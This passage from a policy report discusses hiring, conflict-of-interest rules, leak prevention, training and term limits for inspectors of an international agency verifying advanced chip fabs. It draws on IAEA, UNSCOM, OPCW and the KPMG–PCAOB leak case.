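Older engineers are often easier to afford. Many have paid off a house and raised their children, and a seven-year limit matters little to someone aged 58. They may also have a large severance payment from their last employer. According to a summary by the trade union FNV (2026), compensation under ASML's severance terms of May 2026 can reach €400,000, or two years' salary if that is more, and people aged 60 or over receive four extra months' salary. But the agency could not count on recruiting from Dutch redundancies soon, because ASML has agreed not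 to force anyone out until at least May 2027.

UN pension rules disadvantage engineers hired much after 60. With retirement at 65, an engineer who joins at 61 can serve only four years, too short to qualify for a pension. At P-4 step VI, the engineer would get back about $68,000 in personal contributions, with interest, but none of the roughly $136,000 the agency had paid in. A new agency could let people work until 67 or pay its share into a private pension for those who join late. Otherwise, it could hire the oldest engineers as consultants at a daily rate that makes up for the missing pension.

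### Contracting a firm

Finally, the agency could buy engineering work from a company. The company would pay its engineers market salaries and charge the agency a fee, so no government would have to approve a special pay scale. During the UN's oil-for-food programme in Iraq, the Dutch firm Saybolt monitored the oil leaving the country, and the Swiss firm Cotecna checked goods arriving at the border.

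Those firms had many other customers for the same kind of inspection. But hardly anyone outside ASML and its customers knows EUV machines well, so the most competent contractor would often be the machine's maker, which also earns money from the fab under inspection. An independent firm would first have to hire the same scarce engineers, and the agency would pay the firm's profit margin on top of their salaries. At €1,500 a day, 1,440 field days would cost about €2.2 million a year. The agency would also have less say over which engineers came, and the firm could replace one whom the agency had spent months training.

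Contractors make more sense for work outside the fab, such as examining sample chips. The agency could remove any mark of origin before sending the chips out, and have a second laboratory re-examine some of them as a check. Refurbishers could supply used scanners for training.

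## Preventing conflicts of interest and leaks

An engineer who inspected fabs while employed by ASML would have a conflict of interest. Moving the engineer to the agency's payroll would remove only part of it, because most specialists would come from the companies they inspect or those companies' suppliers, and most would need another job in the same industry after a seven-year term.

In the scanner example, an inspector who once worked for the fab might accept the claimed rework rate of 4% because old colleagues vouch for it. An inspector from a rival company might treat the same figure as a sign of cheating, and a hostile report could help halt a competitor's production line. Even an inspector who judges every fab fairly will leave the agency knowing the doses, error rates and unusual process steps of several leading chipmakers, which their competitors would like to learn. Some inspectors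 might also secretly work for a government that wants to copy the other side's chipmaking or learn where a fab is easiest to sabotage.

Rules against leaks have to work in advance, because the agency cannot take back a secret once a rival has it. The most reliable of these rules keep experts out of fabs altogether. By contrast, the agency can correct a biased judgement later if it keeps the evidence and asks a second specialist to examine it.

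### What IAEA staff undertake

Article VII of the IAEA's Statute, in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, bars staff from seeking or receiving instructions from anyone outside the agency, and member states promise not to try to influence them. Subject to their responsibilities to the agency, staff may not disclose "any industrial secret or other confidential information" that they learn through their duties. The article sets no time limit on this duty, no penalty for breaking it, and no waiting period before an inspector joins a nuclear company.

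Article VII does not mention shares or other financial interests. The ICSC's standards of conduct, which apply across the UN system, partly cover them. Under these standards, staff should disclose possible conflicts of interest in advance, some may have to declare their assets, and former staff may not exploit confidential information. The ICSC wrote the standards for international officials in general, few of whom have a financial stake in what they oversee. A chip agency would need stricter rules because its specialists would often join already owning shares in a company subject to inspection.

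### UNSCOM and American intelligence

The UN Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) in 1991, after the Gulf War, to eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. Governments lent and paid for almost all of its staff, according to *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a retrospective by UNMOVIC, the commission that replaced UNSCOM. This arrangement gave UNSCOM experienced people quickly. Many countries sent their best experts at first but tended to send less experienced ones as the years passed.

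Iraq was partly right when it complained that UNSCOM was collecting intelligence for a few governments. The Clinton administration confirmed that the United States had installed equipment in Iraq to intercept coded radio messages between Iraqi security services. A White House spokesman said everything the United States did was meant to help UNSCOM find what Iraq was hiding, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*.

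A more damaging allegation has weaker support. In March 1999 The Washington Post, citing unnamed officials, described a separate operation that began in 1996. American technicians had installed a radio link to carry pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its Baghdad office, and had allegedly hidden antennas in it to listen to Iraqi military commanders. According to Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, this operation would have gone on without UNSCOM's knowledge and had nothing to do with banned weapons. The White House and the State Department declined to comment directly. The UN secretary-general, UNSCOM's chairman and his predecessor denied knowing about it.

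The same month, a UN panel recommended using UN employees as inspectors wherever possible. Most of the panel's members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA, so the recommendation was not simply a concession to Iraq. In December the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). The UN published the commission's organisational plan the following April (United Nations, 2000). The UN would pay the staff, who could not take instructions from governments. The commission could accept cost-free experts only in special circumstances and with its chairman's approval. Only the chairman and one office would receive intelligence from governments, and the commission was not to pass intelligence back to them.

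UNMOVIC kept perhaps a third of UNSCOM's experienced staff. The new contracts explain only part of this loss, because about two-thirds of UNSCOM's professionals had already left by April 2000, after more than a year without inspections. The shortage became a problem when inspections resumed in late 2002. UNMOVIC had planned to rotate people between fieldwork and analysis, but the two divisions competed for the same few experienced inspectors. Chemical process engineers, missile engineers and fermenter specialists were hard to find under both systems. Few people had ever produced chemical or biological agents in bulk, and they came from very few countries.

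Not everyone thought the loss was serious. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Inexperience marks team of inspectors*, Jon Wolfsthal of the Carnegie Endowment argued that trained and competent people could be useful without being experts in biological weapons. His argument also applies to a chip agency's generalists, but not to its specialists. UNMOVIC considered the change worthwhile because the inspectors came from so many countries that Iraq could no longer accuse every team of having a hidden agenda. But UNMOVIC was judging its own design, and the war ended its inspections after less than four months.

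UN contracts would not have prevented the eavesdropping the Post described, because the antennas were in equipment American technicians had installed. UNMOVIC also bought most of its own instruments, which addressed that risk more directly. If a government offered a chip agency free cameras or wafer counters, the agency would need engineers from other countries to take some apart before using them.

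### How KPMG got its inspectors' plans

Inspectors who leak to companies may do more damage to a chip agency than inspectors who spy for governments. The best-documented case of such leaks comes from accounting. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit companies listed on American stock markets. Its inspectors belong to the same profession as the auditors, and POGO's *How Accountants Took Washington's Revolving Door to a Criminal Extreme* describes "a thin, porous border" between them. After the PCAOB's 2013 inspections found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits examined, KPMG hired one of the officials who had been inspecting it.

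*In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes what happened next, and KPMG admitted the facts in it. Before leaving the PCAOB in April 2015, Brian Sweet copied confidential files to a personal hard drive, including the list of KPMG audits that the PCAOB would inspect that year and the criteria for choosing them. On Sweet's first day at KPMG, senior partners asked him about the inspections over lunch. Sweet testified that one of them told him the next day to remember where his paycheck came from. Within days, he had handed over the list.

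Sweet also pressed KPMG to hire a friend, the PCAOB inspector Cynthia Holder, who sent Sweet a confidential document while KPMG was considering hiring her. Holder joined the firm that August. In March 2016 another PCAOB inspector, Jeffrey Wada, missed a promotion, then phoned Holder and read her the names of 13 KPMG clients due for inspection. According to the SEC's *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data* (2018), Wada was looking for a job at KPMG at the time.

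KPMG had already issued its reports on those audits, but its staff could still edit the supporting files for 45 days. They reviewed and revised the files of seven banks. The PCAOB then found no fault with how KPMG had checked the banks' general allowances for bad loans, an area it had often criticised, and it praised the quality of two of the audits. After the leak came to light, the PCAOB inspected the audits of ten other banks and found deficiencies in six. The scheme ended in early 2017, when Wada passed on a list of 47 planned inspections and a KPMG partner who received a warning became suspicious. The partner's concerns reached the firm's management, which told the PCAOB.

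KPMG paid a $50 million penalty, which also covered cheating by its auditors on training exams. Sweet, Holder and two KPMG partners pleaded guilty. A jury convicted Wada and a third partner, David Middendorf, of wire fraud in March 2019 but acquitted them of conspiring to defraud the SEC. The judge sentenced Middendorf to a year and a day in prison and Wada to nine months, and both stayed free during their appeals.

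The courts later threw out all the convictions. In 2022 the appeals court ruled in another case that a government agency's confidential plans for new regulations were not the "property" that the wire fraud law requires. In July 2023 prosecutors conceded in a filing, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *Motion Information Statement*, that the PCAOB's lists were not property either, and asked to drop the case. By March 2024 the courts had also thrown out the convictions of the four who had pleaded guilty, according to Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024). Holder had already served eight months in prison. The reversals were based on the law and did not affect the facts that KPMG had admitted.

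A chip agreement should require its members to make leaking inspection plans a separate crime. Most countries already punish the theft of a fab's process data as a trade secret, but those laws may not cover a list of visit dates, which may have no commercial value except to someone violating the agreement. The agency would also have to waive an accused inspector's legal immunity before a member could prosecute.

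A leaked inspection calendar would be very useful to a cheating fab. In the earlier example, inspectors came in six randomly chosen months of the year, and a secret three-month batch had a 9% chance of escaping every visit. A fab with the whole calendar could look for three months in a row without a visit, and it would find them in 61% of years (567 of the 924 ways to choose six months out of twelve). The agency could avoid this by drawing each month's visits at the last moment instead of setting a calendar in advance.

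The PCAOB had rules against most of this. Its *Ethics Code*, largely in force since 2003, requires staff to keep information confidential even after they leave. Before discussing a job with an audit firm, they must disclose the firm's name and withdraw from matters that affect it. But Sweet could still copy the files, and Wada could get the list of KPMG inspections even after moving to a team that inspected another firm. Removing inspectors from a case does little to prevent leaks if they can still open its files.

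### Why chipmakers would worry

Chipmakers already suspect former employees of doing what Sweet did. According to an indictment reported by the Taipei Times (2026), an engineer who had moved from TSMC to Tokyo Electron repeatedly asked two TSMC employees for trade secrets between mid-2023 and early 2025. Tokyo Electron allegedly used the secrets to improve its etching machines and win orders for TSMC's 2-nanometre process.

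In April 2026 a court sentenced the former engineer to ten years in prison. It sentenced three TSMC employees to two, three and six years, according to Focus Taiwan (2026), and gave an employee of Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary a suspended sentence. It also fined the subsidiary NT$150 million ($4.8 million). The defendants could still appeal.

The alleged aim was to sell better machines to TSMC itself, but Tokyo Electron also supplies Samsung and Intel (Fortune, 2025). Those two competitors might then have benefited somewhat from TSMC's work without seeing any of its documents. An inspector could learn the same kind of information without having friends inside TSMC, because the agency would have a right to ask for it.

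Retirement doesn't rule out conflicts of interest or leaks either. In November 2025 TSMC sued Lo Wei-jen, a senior vice-president who had retired that summer and joined Intel, arguing that Lo would probably pass on its secrets. Intel rejected the allegation. A month later, South Korean prosecutors charged ten people over the alleged leak of Samsung memory technology to the Chinese company CXMT. The prosecutors alleged that one engineer had copied out hundreds of process steps by hand.

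### Disclosure, shares and notebooks

The cheapest remedy is disclosure, with each specialist declaring past employers, shares, pension rights, relatives in the industry and any talks about a future job. The agency could then avoid many assignments that create conflicts of interest, but only if specialists tell the truth. Someone who plans to sell secrets will not declare it, so checks on who opens and copies files would be more likely to catch that person.

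Inspectors who sell their shares in a company have one less reason to favour it. The PCAOB bars its staff from any financial interest in an audit firm, although they may keep pensions and stock bonuses they earned earlier. A chip agency would have to bar shares in toolmakers such as ASML and chip designers such as Nvidia, whose production the inspectors would see. Funds are harder to deal with because TSMC makes up so much of Taiwan's stock market that even a broad Taiwanese fund is largely an investment in TSMC. The agency could ask specialists to hold only global funds. These rules would not address friendships with former colleagues, which mattered more in the KPMG leak than shares did.

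Mixed teams make favouritism harder. If the specialist on a team of three once worked for the host, the two generalists could come from countries without a stake in the result. They would notice private conversations or a skipped check. They might not notice that the specialist had accepted a poor technical explanation, so a second specialist with a different background would have to examine the same records. Sending both specialists to the fab would double the number the agency needs and let more people see each fab's secrets.

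Harack and colleagues call this kind of problem the transparency-security tradeoff, because what one side must reveal to prove that it is complying may make it less secure. Limiting what inspectors see and record can ease the problem. UNMOVIC planned to share sensitive information only with staff who needed it. In a fab, an on-site computer could check the rework rate against the model fab's range and show the inspectors only whether it fits. The specialist would see the actual rate only if it fell outside the range. Inspectors would leave their phones outside and write on the agency's devices.

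The detailed notes could stay at the fab in a cabinet with one agency seal and one company seal. If a dispute arose, a second specialist could read them there. This would preserve the evidence without sending process data abroad, although the agency would have to trust its seal. Limits on recording would probably stop bulk theft but do little to protect a single valuable idea. The engineer in the Samsung case allegedly needed only pen and paper, and a good process engineer can remember the few numbers that matter.

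### Too friendly to TSMC, too dangerous to Samsung

The agency could prevent favouritism through recusal, which means keeping inspectors away from companies in which they have an interest. A former TSMC engineer, for example, would not inspect TSMC. But Samsung and Intel would object to the same engineer, who might later take what he or she learned back to Taiwan. If the agency barred inspectors from both their former employers and those employers' competitors, the engineer could not enter any leading logic fab. The table applies these two rules to specialists from different employers.

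| Former employer | Fabs closed by recusal | Fabs also closed if rivals can object | Advanced logic fabs left |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | TSMC | Samsung, Intel, SMIC, Rapidus | None |
| Samsung | Samsung | TSMC, Intel, SMIC, Rapidus, memory makers | None |
| Intel | Intel | TSMC, Samsung, SMIC, Rapidus | None |
| SK Hynix or Micron | Its own memory fabs | Samsung and other memory makers | TSMC, Intel, SMIC, Rapidus |
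| ASML | Perhaps customers the engineer served | None, as ASML has no EUV rival | Most |

Suppose that half of the 28 specialists in the earlier example are process engineers, and that ten of those 14 come from TSMC, Samsung or Intel. Suppose also that 20 of the 60 fabs make advanced logic chips and need six visits each a year, or 120 in total. Under both rules, only the other four process engineers could inspect those fabs. With 51 field days each and four days per visit, they could make 51 visits a year, fewer than half of those needed, even if they visited no other fabs. Most of them would also be memory engineers, who know EUV scanners but have less experience of logic processes.

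Field service engineers from ASML would have to fill the gap. They have worked in the fabs of many companies, which are used to letting them in. But they are better at judging repairs than whether a fab needs so many test wafers. An engineer who has spent eight years keeping TSMC's scanners running may also feel like a member of its staff, and the Tokyo Electron case has made suppliers look less neutral.

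The agency could avoid the double exclusion by dropping one of the two rules, probably recusal. A former TSMC engineer inspecting TSMC would learn relatively little that the company would mind them knowing, and is especially well placed to judge whether its explanations are plausible. The engineer might favour TSMC, but a second specialist can detect that by reading the sealed notes. At Samsung, the same engineer might be fair and still leave with valuable confidential information, and no later review can undo that.

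Letting inspectors visit a former employer's factories is risky because both the KPMG leak and the TSMC thefts depended on people who knew each other from work. China would also have good reason to distrust a former TSMC engineer's report on the company. The agency should therefore allow such visits only after a waiting period, and the second specialist should come from outside TSMC and its allies where possible. It should also not tell the former employee the date until the last moment. Rivals could still agree to admit particular inspectors. Intel, for example, might prefer a TSMC veteran near retirement to a young engineer who will soon need a job.

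### How long a cooling-off period should last

A cooling-off period before inspectors start work gives old loyalties time to fade, but it also lets their knowledge go out of date. TSMC began volume production at 5 nanometres in 2020, at 3 nanometres at the end of 2022 and at 2 nanometres in late 2025, so a new generation arrives every two to three years. An engineer who left at the end of 2025, waited two years and then trained for six months would finish in mid-2028, the year in which TSMC plans to introduce its 1.4-nanometre process.

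Large AI chips often use a process that has already been in production for a year or more, so in 2028 the engineer, though a generation behind, would probably still know the process behind many of them. By the end of a seven-year term, the gap would be much wider. Terence Taylor, a former chief inspector for UNSCOM, recommended in *Building on the Experience* (2004) that permanent staff preserve knowledge of procedures and politics, while the agency regularly replaces its technical experts as the science advances.

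Few engineers would wait two years without pay before starting, so the agency should hire them at once and restrict their assignments. The PCAOB similarly bars staff in their first 12 months from taking part in decisions that materially affect an employer they left within the past five years. A chip agency could use that year for training and for visits to fabs that make older chips. If the restriction lasted two years, specialists would spend 29% of a seven-year term away from the fabs they know best, and the agency would need up to 39 specialists to keep 28 available for those fabs at all times. With a one-year restriction, it would need about 33. One year seems long enough if a second specialist reviews the results.

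Inspectors who leave pose a different risk. After the KPMG leak, the PCAOB barred senior staff for one year from seeking jobs at the firms they inspect, according to *PCAOB imposes one-year revolving door ban after alleged KPMG leak* (Haggerty, 2018). A new chairman was soon reviewing the rule. A one-year gap would have made Sweet's list of 2015 inspections useless, but the criteria for choosing them would still have been useful. The rule would not have stopped Wada, who leaked while still employed.

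For fabs, two years would be better, because most of what an inspector has seen would then be about a generation old. The agency should pay for the wait, or good engineers will refuse the job. With 28 specialists on seven-year terms, about four leave each year and eight are waiting at any time. At the P-4 salary used earlier, paying them in full would cost

8 × $147,082 = $1.18 million a year, or about €1 million.

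That is less than 2% of the €57 million estimated for the agency. Inspectors could spend the time teaching recruits or working for a university, which would reduce the cost.

A two-year ban on industry jobs would protect TSMC from Intel or Samsung better than from companies further behind. A chipmaker still learning to make 5-nanometre chips would gladly hire someone who had inspected a fab that has made them since 2020. Taiwan still treats 14-nanometre processes as secret, though chipmakers introduced them more than ten years ago. Taiwan and the United States would therefore want a longer ban on jobs at companies such as SMIC, and China would object to a rule that let Taiwanese inspectors return to their industry sooner than Chinese ones. An equal ban for everyone is easier to negotiate, but the agency would then have to rely on limiting what inspectors see.

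## Training inspectors and keeping them

Specialists barred from inspecting the leading fabs in their first year can spend half of that year in training, which is about as long as the IAEA takes to train its own recruits. Those recruits already know something about nuclear technology and mostly have to learn how to inspect. A fab engineer who joined a chip agency would be in the same position. The chip agency's generalists would also have to learn about fabs.

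### How the IAEA trains inspectors

New IAEA inspectors take the Introductory Course on Agency Safeguards (ICAS), which has ten modules and lasts six months. It lasted ten weeks in 2001, according to the IAEA Bulletin (2001), and three months around 2010. Inspectors now have more instruments and data to master, which probably explains some of the growth.

Part of the course covers law and organisation, including what the IAEA's agreements with states allow an inspector to do. The practical lessons teach recruits to audit a plant's accounts of its nuclear material, use seals and cameras, and measure the material without damaging it, usually by detecting the radiation it gives off. Recruits also learn to record their results. In the IAEA class of around 2010, thirteen recruits sat written and oral tests.

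After the lessons, recruits rehearse a whole inspection at a nuclear power plant, which is called a comprehensive inspection exercise. They audit the plant's records, check its fresh and spent fuel, examine the seals and cameras, and document everything as they would on a real inspection. The IAEA held three of these exercises in the year to June 2025. Under the system the IAEA Bulletin described, new inspectors then went into the field with experienced colleagues, and within a year or two they took further courses on measurement and on more complicated plants.

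Experienced staff keep taking courses too. In the year to June 2025 the IAEA ran 47 different courses for its safeguards staff, or 78 counting repeats. It held 34 of these outside Vienna, mostly at nuclear facilities in member states, because it has no power reactor or enrichment plant of its own where inspectors could practise. The host countries also lend staff. *The United Kingdom Support Programme to IAEA Safeguards*, a report by Britain's national nuclear laboratory (UKNNL), describes that country's contribution. Between April 2021 and March 2024 the programme gave more than £5 million in money and services to over 35 IAEA tasks, including several training courses.

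Some of these courses have little to do with nuclear technology. Former diplomats teach senior inspectors how to negotiate when a plant's staff or a government disagrees with them. By 2001 the IAEA also had a course on observation, in which inspectors practised noticing and remembering equipment that didn't fit a state's declaration. Chip inspectors would need this training more than nuclear inspectors do if they had to leave their phones outside the fab and their notes in a sealed cabinet.

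### Learning an enrichment plant

Enrichment plants resemble fabs in that few companies run them and the machines are secret. Inspectors can start learning about them before ICAS from *Uranium Enrichment Plant Characteristics*, a manual that Whitaker (2019) revised for Oak Ridge National Laboratory. ICAS assumes that students know basic nuclear technology, but someone who has spent a career at reactors may never have seen a centrifuge. The manual explains how centrifuges and cascades work, and includes practice calculations and a glossary for people who learned the subject in another language. Five companion manuals cover other kinds of facility.

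A later course prepares inspectors for unannounced visits to the halls that contain the cascades. In 2008 the IAEA asked Britain for access to the halls at Capenhurst, in north-west England, so that it could train inspectors there. The course now rotates between Capenhurst, Almelo in the Netherlands and Gronau in Germany. Urenco owns all three plants, so inspectors who train there learn how one company builds enrichment plants, and an Iranian hall may look quite different.

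Capenhurst also has a decommissioned centrifuge plant, which Urenco is turning into a training centre with the IAEA and the British, Dutch, German and American governments. According to Urenco's *Centre of excellence for non-proliferation and safeguards announced* (2024), it was to be fully operational in 2025. At a closed plant, trainees can open equipment, measure it and make mistakes without stopping production. A chip agency could use a closed production line the same way, but it would have to find one before the owner sold the machines.

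### Teaching engineers to inspect, or inspectors about fabs

Chipmakers' training gives some idea of how long it would take to turn an experienced inspector into a fab specialist. TSMC sent about 600 engineers hired for its Arizona fabs to train in Taiwan, typically for 12 to 18 months. Most already had engineering degrees, and each had to learn one job in one company's process. An inspector would have to understand several companies' processes, though not run them.

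ASML trains its own and its customers' engineers on real scanners. It has training centres in the Netherlands and near its customers. Its EUV centre in Tainan, Taiwan, opened in 2020 and can train about 360 engineers a year, and a newer centre in Phoenix, Arizona, can train more than 1,000. A newcomer probably needs about a year of courses and supervised work before repairing an EUV machine alone.

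At the other extreme, community colleges around Phoenix teach a ten-day, 40-hour course for people who want entry-level technician jobs. Graduates know how to dress for a cleanroom, what the main machines do and which chemicals are dangerous. A generalist inspector needs to know more than this, but far less than TSMC's engineers learned in Taiwan.

If the agency wants specialists, it should teach engineers to inspect. Training a nuclear inspector as a process engineer would take up to a fifth of a seven-year term, and the inspector would still not have seen enough production problems to tell whether a 4% rework rate is believable. An engineer already has that experience and can learn to inspect in about six months. If the agency wants generalists, it should teach inspectors about fabs instead.

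However, an engineer who has spent twenty years finding out why wafers fail will look for a technical cause and may help the host find one, while an auditor is more likely to wonder whether the host is lying. Engineers therefore need a lot of practice with explanations that are technically plausible but false. The American nuclear regulator, the NRC, requires its fuel-plant inspectors to take courses in interviewing and in investigating the causes of incidents. It excuses inspectors who check material accounts from a self-study course on enrichment processes, so it too seems to think that people can check accounts without an engineer's knowledge of the plant.

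### A model curriculum

The IAEA designs its training by listing what an inspector must be able to do, building lessons around the list and then testing whether the lessons worked. For a chip agency, the list could be the seven tasks of a fab inspection, from matching scanners to questioning staff. The table sets out a 26-week course, the same length as ICAS. The way the weeks are divided is a proposal, and the agency would learn from the first two or three cohorts where it is wrong.

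| Subject | Generalist, weeks | Specialist, weeks |
|---|---|---|
| The agreement, inspectors' rights, confidentiality | 2 | 2 |
| How a fab works and how to stay safe in one | 5 | 0 |
| Records, counting and sampling | 3 | 3 |
| Seals, cameras and wafer counters | 3 | 2 |
| Identifying scanners, masks and dies | 3 | 2 |
| Observation, interviews and reports | 2 | 3 |
| Testing a fab's explanations | 1 | 4 |
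| The other kind of engineer's work | 0 | 4 |
| Practice in a working fab | 3 | 2 |
| Mock inspections | 2 | 2 |
| Real inspections with an experienced colleague | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 26 | 26 |

In the four weeks on each other's work, process engineers would learn how technicians maintain a scanner, and field service engineers would learn how a fab controls its process. A month would not make them experts, but it would let the agency send one specialist on most visits instead of two. In the weeks on explanations, specialists would work through real logs that instructors had altered, as in the example of the scanner with the missing exposures. Generalists would spend one week on the subject, mainly to learn when to call a specialist.

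Safety training needs enough time because fabs use gases that are poisonous or catch fire in air, and an inspector who doesn't know the alarms is a danger to the hosts. Before the course, recruits could study a scanner manual modelled on Whitaker's, with photographs showing where each maker puts its serial numbers. ASML and its Japanese competitors would have to help write it.

The first class would have no experienced colleagues to accompany on inspections. The agency could borrow experienced inspectors from the IAEA for a few months to show the recruits how to open an inspection, deal with an obstructive host and write a report that a government can't easily dispute.

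### A mock inspection with planted discrepancies

The course would end with two mock inspections, each in a fab or on a training line that the recruits had not seen. Before they arrived, instructors would plant ten discrepancies. They might move an identity plate from one scanner to another, replace a seal with a convincing copy, delete a night's exposures from a log, or put a mask for an unlisted product in the store. They would also prepare ten oddities with innocent explanations, such as a gap in a log from a power cut that the maintenance records confirm.

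The recruits get the fab's declaration, the floor plan and two days on site. Staff from the host fab or retired engineers play the managers and answer some of the recruits' questions falsely. The recruits work in threes, as they would on a real visit, but each hands in a separate list of findings before they compare notes, so that one strong recruit's work can't hide the weakness of the other two.

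A reasonable pass mark is 16 of the 20 planted discrepancies over the two exercises. The table shows how often a good inspector would fail and a weak one would pass, assuming the good inspector has a 90% chance of finding each discrepancy and the weak one has a 60% chance.

| Pass mark | Weak inspector passes | Good inspector fails |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 17% | 7% |
| 16 of 20 | 5% | 4% |
| 18 of 20 | 0.4% | 32% |

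One exercise with ten discrepancies would pass too many weak inspectors, and a pass mark of 18 would fail a third of the good ones. The calculation treats all discrepancies as independent and equally hard to find, which they wouldn't be, so the real error rates would be somewhat higher. Recruits who miss something as serious as an undeclared scanner should repeat the exercise whatever their total score.

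A recruit who reported everything would find every violation but would be useless as an inspector, because each false alarm takes up a specialist's time and erodes the host's goodwill. The agency should therefore also require that recruits report no more than four of the 20 innocent oddities as violations.

The agency could add a test for specialists, who would hear 20 technical explanations, ten of them false, and have to judge at least 16 correctly. Someone who guessed at random would pass 0.6% of the time. An engineer who believed every explanation would get ten right and fail.

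Inspectors work in teams, so a mark of 80% is less worrying than it may look for someone who guards against secret chip production. If two generalists each found 80% of the discrepancies and searched the same places independently, they would together miss only 4%. In practice the team would miss more, because they would divide up the fab and share blind spots from taking the same course.

The test also covers only tricks the instructors thought of. Former field service engineers and refurbishers could invent better ones. The agency would have to change the discrepancies for every class, since recruits talk to each other and the host's staff would have seen the old ones.

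### Who lends the fab

In the model curriculum, each class of generalists needs a fab or a realistic production line for five weeks, three for practice and two for mock inspections. Three classes a year would need 15 weeks. If five host countries shared the work equally, each would provide three weeks a year. That is tolerable for a fab that makes older chips, but much less so for one with EUV scanners, where losing a day's production is very expensive.

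The agency could build its own training site instead. The IAEA opened one near Vienna for courses on protecting nuclear material from theft and sabotage. The 2,000-square-metre centre cost €18 million, which 15 donors paid, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA unveils nuclear security training centre*. A chip agency could probably equip a similar building with a few old DUV scanners and a working set of seals, cameras and counters.

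A new EUV scanner costs roughly €200 million, over three times the €57 million a year estimated for the whole agency, so ASML or a chipmaker would have to lend one or donate a retired early model. A scanner that no longer works would do for most lessons, because inspectors have to identify the machine and read its records. It might also be easier to get an export licence for teaching Chinese recruits on a broken scanner.

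If the agency depended on borrowed sites for training, the hosts would have some power over it. A state that disliked an inspection report could refuse to host the next class by claiming its fab was too busy. The hosts' engineers would also learn what inspectors look for and how they can miss it. Recruits who trained only at TSMC might assume that the whole industry works the same way, just as nuclear inspectors who train at Urenco's plants see only Urenco's centrifuges.

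The agreement could reduce these problems by requiring every member with advanced fabs to provide a fixed number of training weeks. The agency should have at least two hosts for each important skill, and one of the DUV sites should be in China. It should hold mock inspections only at its own site or at fabs that make older chips, where a host would learn less useful information by watching.

### Seven-year limits

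If the agency copied the IAEA's normal limit on length of service, most of the inspectors it trained would leave within seven years. Such limits keep inspectors from growing too comfortable with their hosts. They also let an agency correct its mix of nationalities, which it couldn't do if staff never left. The IAEA's General Conference, the yearly meeting of its members, has asked the agency to use retirements and its rotation policy to bring in people from under-represented countries (IAEA, 2025).

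Limiting how long inspectors can serve means losing experienced staff. In 2005 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) warned that the IAEA would lose more than half of its senior inspectors within five years because it made staff retire at 62, according to the Arms Control Association's *GAO Calls for IAEA Improvements*. Employers were competing fiercely for the few people then looking for nuclear jobs. A State Department official later told the GAO there was consensus on raising the retirement age, which is now normally 65. The IAEA can also keep some staff for longer than seven years.

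Experience is also unevenly spread. According to the GAO, the IAEA planned in 2016 to move 18 experienced inspectors to its Iran task force to monitor the 2015 nuclear agreement. A chip agency would have to decide whether to move its own experienced inspectors whenever one country's fabs aroused suspicion, and with only 28 specialists it could hardly spare even five for long.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has set stricter limits on how long staff may serve and has had more trouble. It calls itself a "non-career organisation", and nearly all its professional staff may serve for at most seven years, though language staff are exempt (OPCW 2023). The limit made inspectors hard to replace because hardly anyone outside a few governments has handled chemical weapons. The United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in 2023, so the number of people with that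 experience is falling.

Member states have dealt with this by making exceptions. In December 2014 they allowed the director-general to rehire former inspectors and asked for a review after three years. They renewed the permission in 2017, and in 2019 they concluded that rehiring was still important for ensuring that the inspectorate had the expertise it needed (OPCW, 2019). They adopted further decisions on rehiring in 2022 and 2024, and in 2023 they acknowledged that the limit might keep the secretariat from carrying out its mandate as well as it could (OPCW, 2023). In March 2025 the OPCW's Executive Council amended the policy itself to allow rehiring in exceptional cases (OPCW, 2025).

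Governments that wanted a seven-year limit have kept an exception for inspectors for more than ten years, which is good evidence that the OPCW could not easily replace its inspectors. These decisions don't measure how much expertise it lost.

A chip agency could avoid the problem by setting different terms for its two kinds of inspector. This would follow the advice of Taylor, the former UNSCOM inspector, to keep permanent staff for procedures and replace technical experts regularly. If specialists served seven years and generalists stayed for 14 on average, the agency would have to replace four of its 28 specialists and four of its 57 generalists a year. That is eight people, instead of the 12 it would need to replace if everyone left after seven years. One class of 11 a year would be enough, even if a few inspectors left early.

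Some inspectors would leave because the travel is hard on families. Around 2010, IAEA inspectors travelled for up to 100 days a year and could be away for four weeks at a time. Generalists who stayed for 14 years would need to change regions every few years, or they would get to know the same fab managers too well.

Rehiring could work better for chips than it has for chemical weapons. A specialist who leaves, waits out the ban on industry jobs and then spends three years in a fab would return with fresh knowledge and need only a short course. The agency would have to treat returning specialists as new recruits with a new conflict of interest, and bar them from inspecting their latest employer for another year.

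Departing specialists can also pass on some of what they know. If each of the four who leave every year overlapped with a successor for three months, the extra salary at the P-4 rate used earlier would be

4 × ¼ × $147,082 = $147,082 a year.

That is little to give up for introductions to the hosts and an account of which explanations turned out to be false. The British programme has used 3D computer models of important nuclear facilities to help the IAEA keep knowledge when staff leave. Chipmakers would probably not let a model of a leading fab leave the building, but an inspector could consult one there before a visit.

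### Keeping up with new processes

Nuclear plants change slowly enough for a training manual to last. Oak Ridge first issued the enrichment manual in 1985 and revised it in 2005 and 2019. The IAEA prepares early for new designs. Its 2026 safeguards symposium was to include a training day on new reactor designs and technologies, according to Madden (2026) in *Viewpoint*. A manual on fabs would need revising with every new process generation, or every two to three years.

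Some changes would mislead even a careful generalist. Intel's 18A process, in production since 2025, puts the power wiring on the back of the wafer. To reach the back, the fab bonds the wafer to a second one and grinds away most of the first wafer's silicon. An inspector who counted wafers going in and coming out could wrongly conclude that half were missing. ASML's latest type of EUV scanner projects a field half as large as its predecessors', so a large die no longer fits in one field. An estimate of the new scanner's output that ignored this would be wrong.

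Refresher courses should therefore follow the industry's calendar. When a chipmaker announces a date for volume production, the panel that maintains the model fab would revise its ranges, and the agency would send specialists to a research fab such as Imec's. The specialists would then brief the generalists before anyone inspected the new line. The panel should expect its first ranges to be poor, since error rates are high and change quickly while a process is new.

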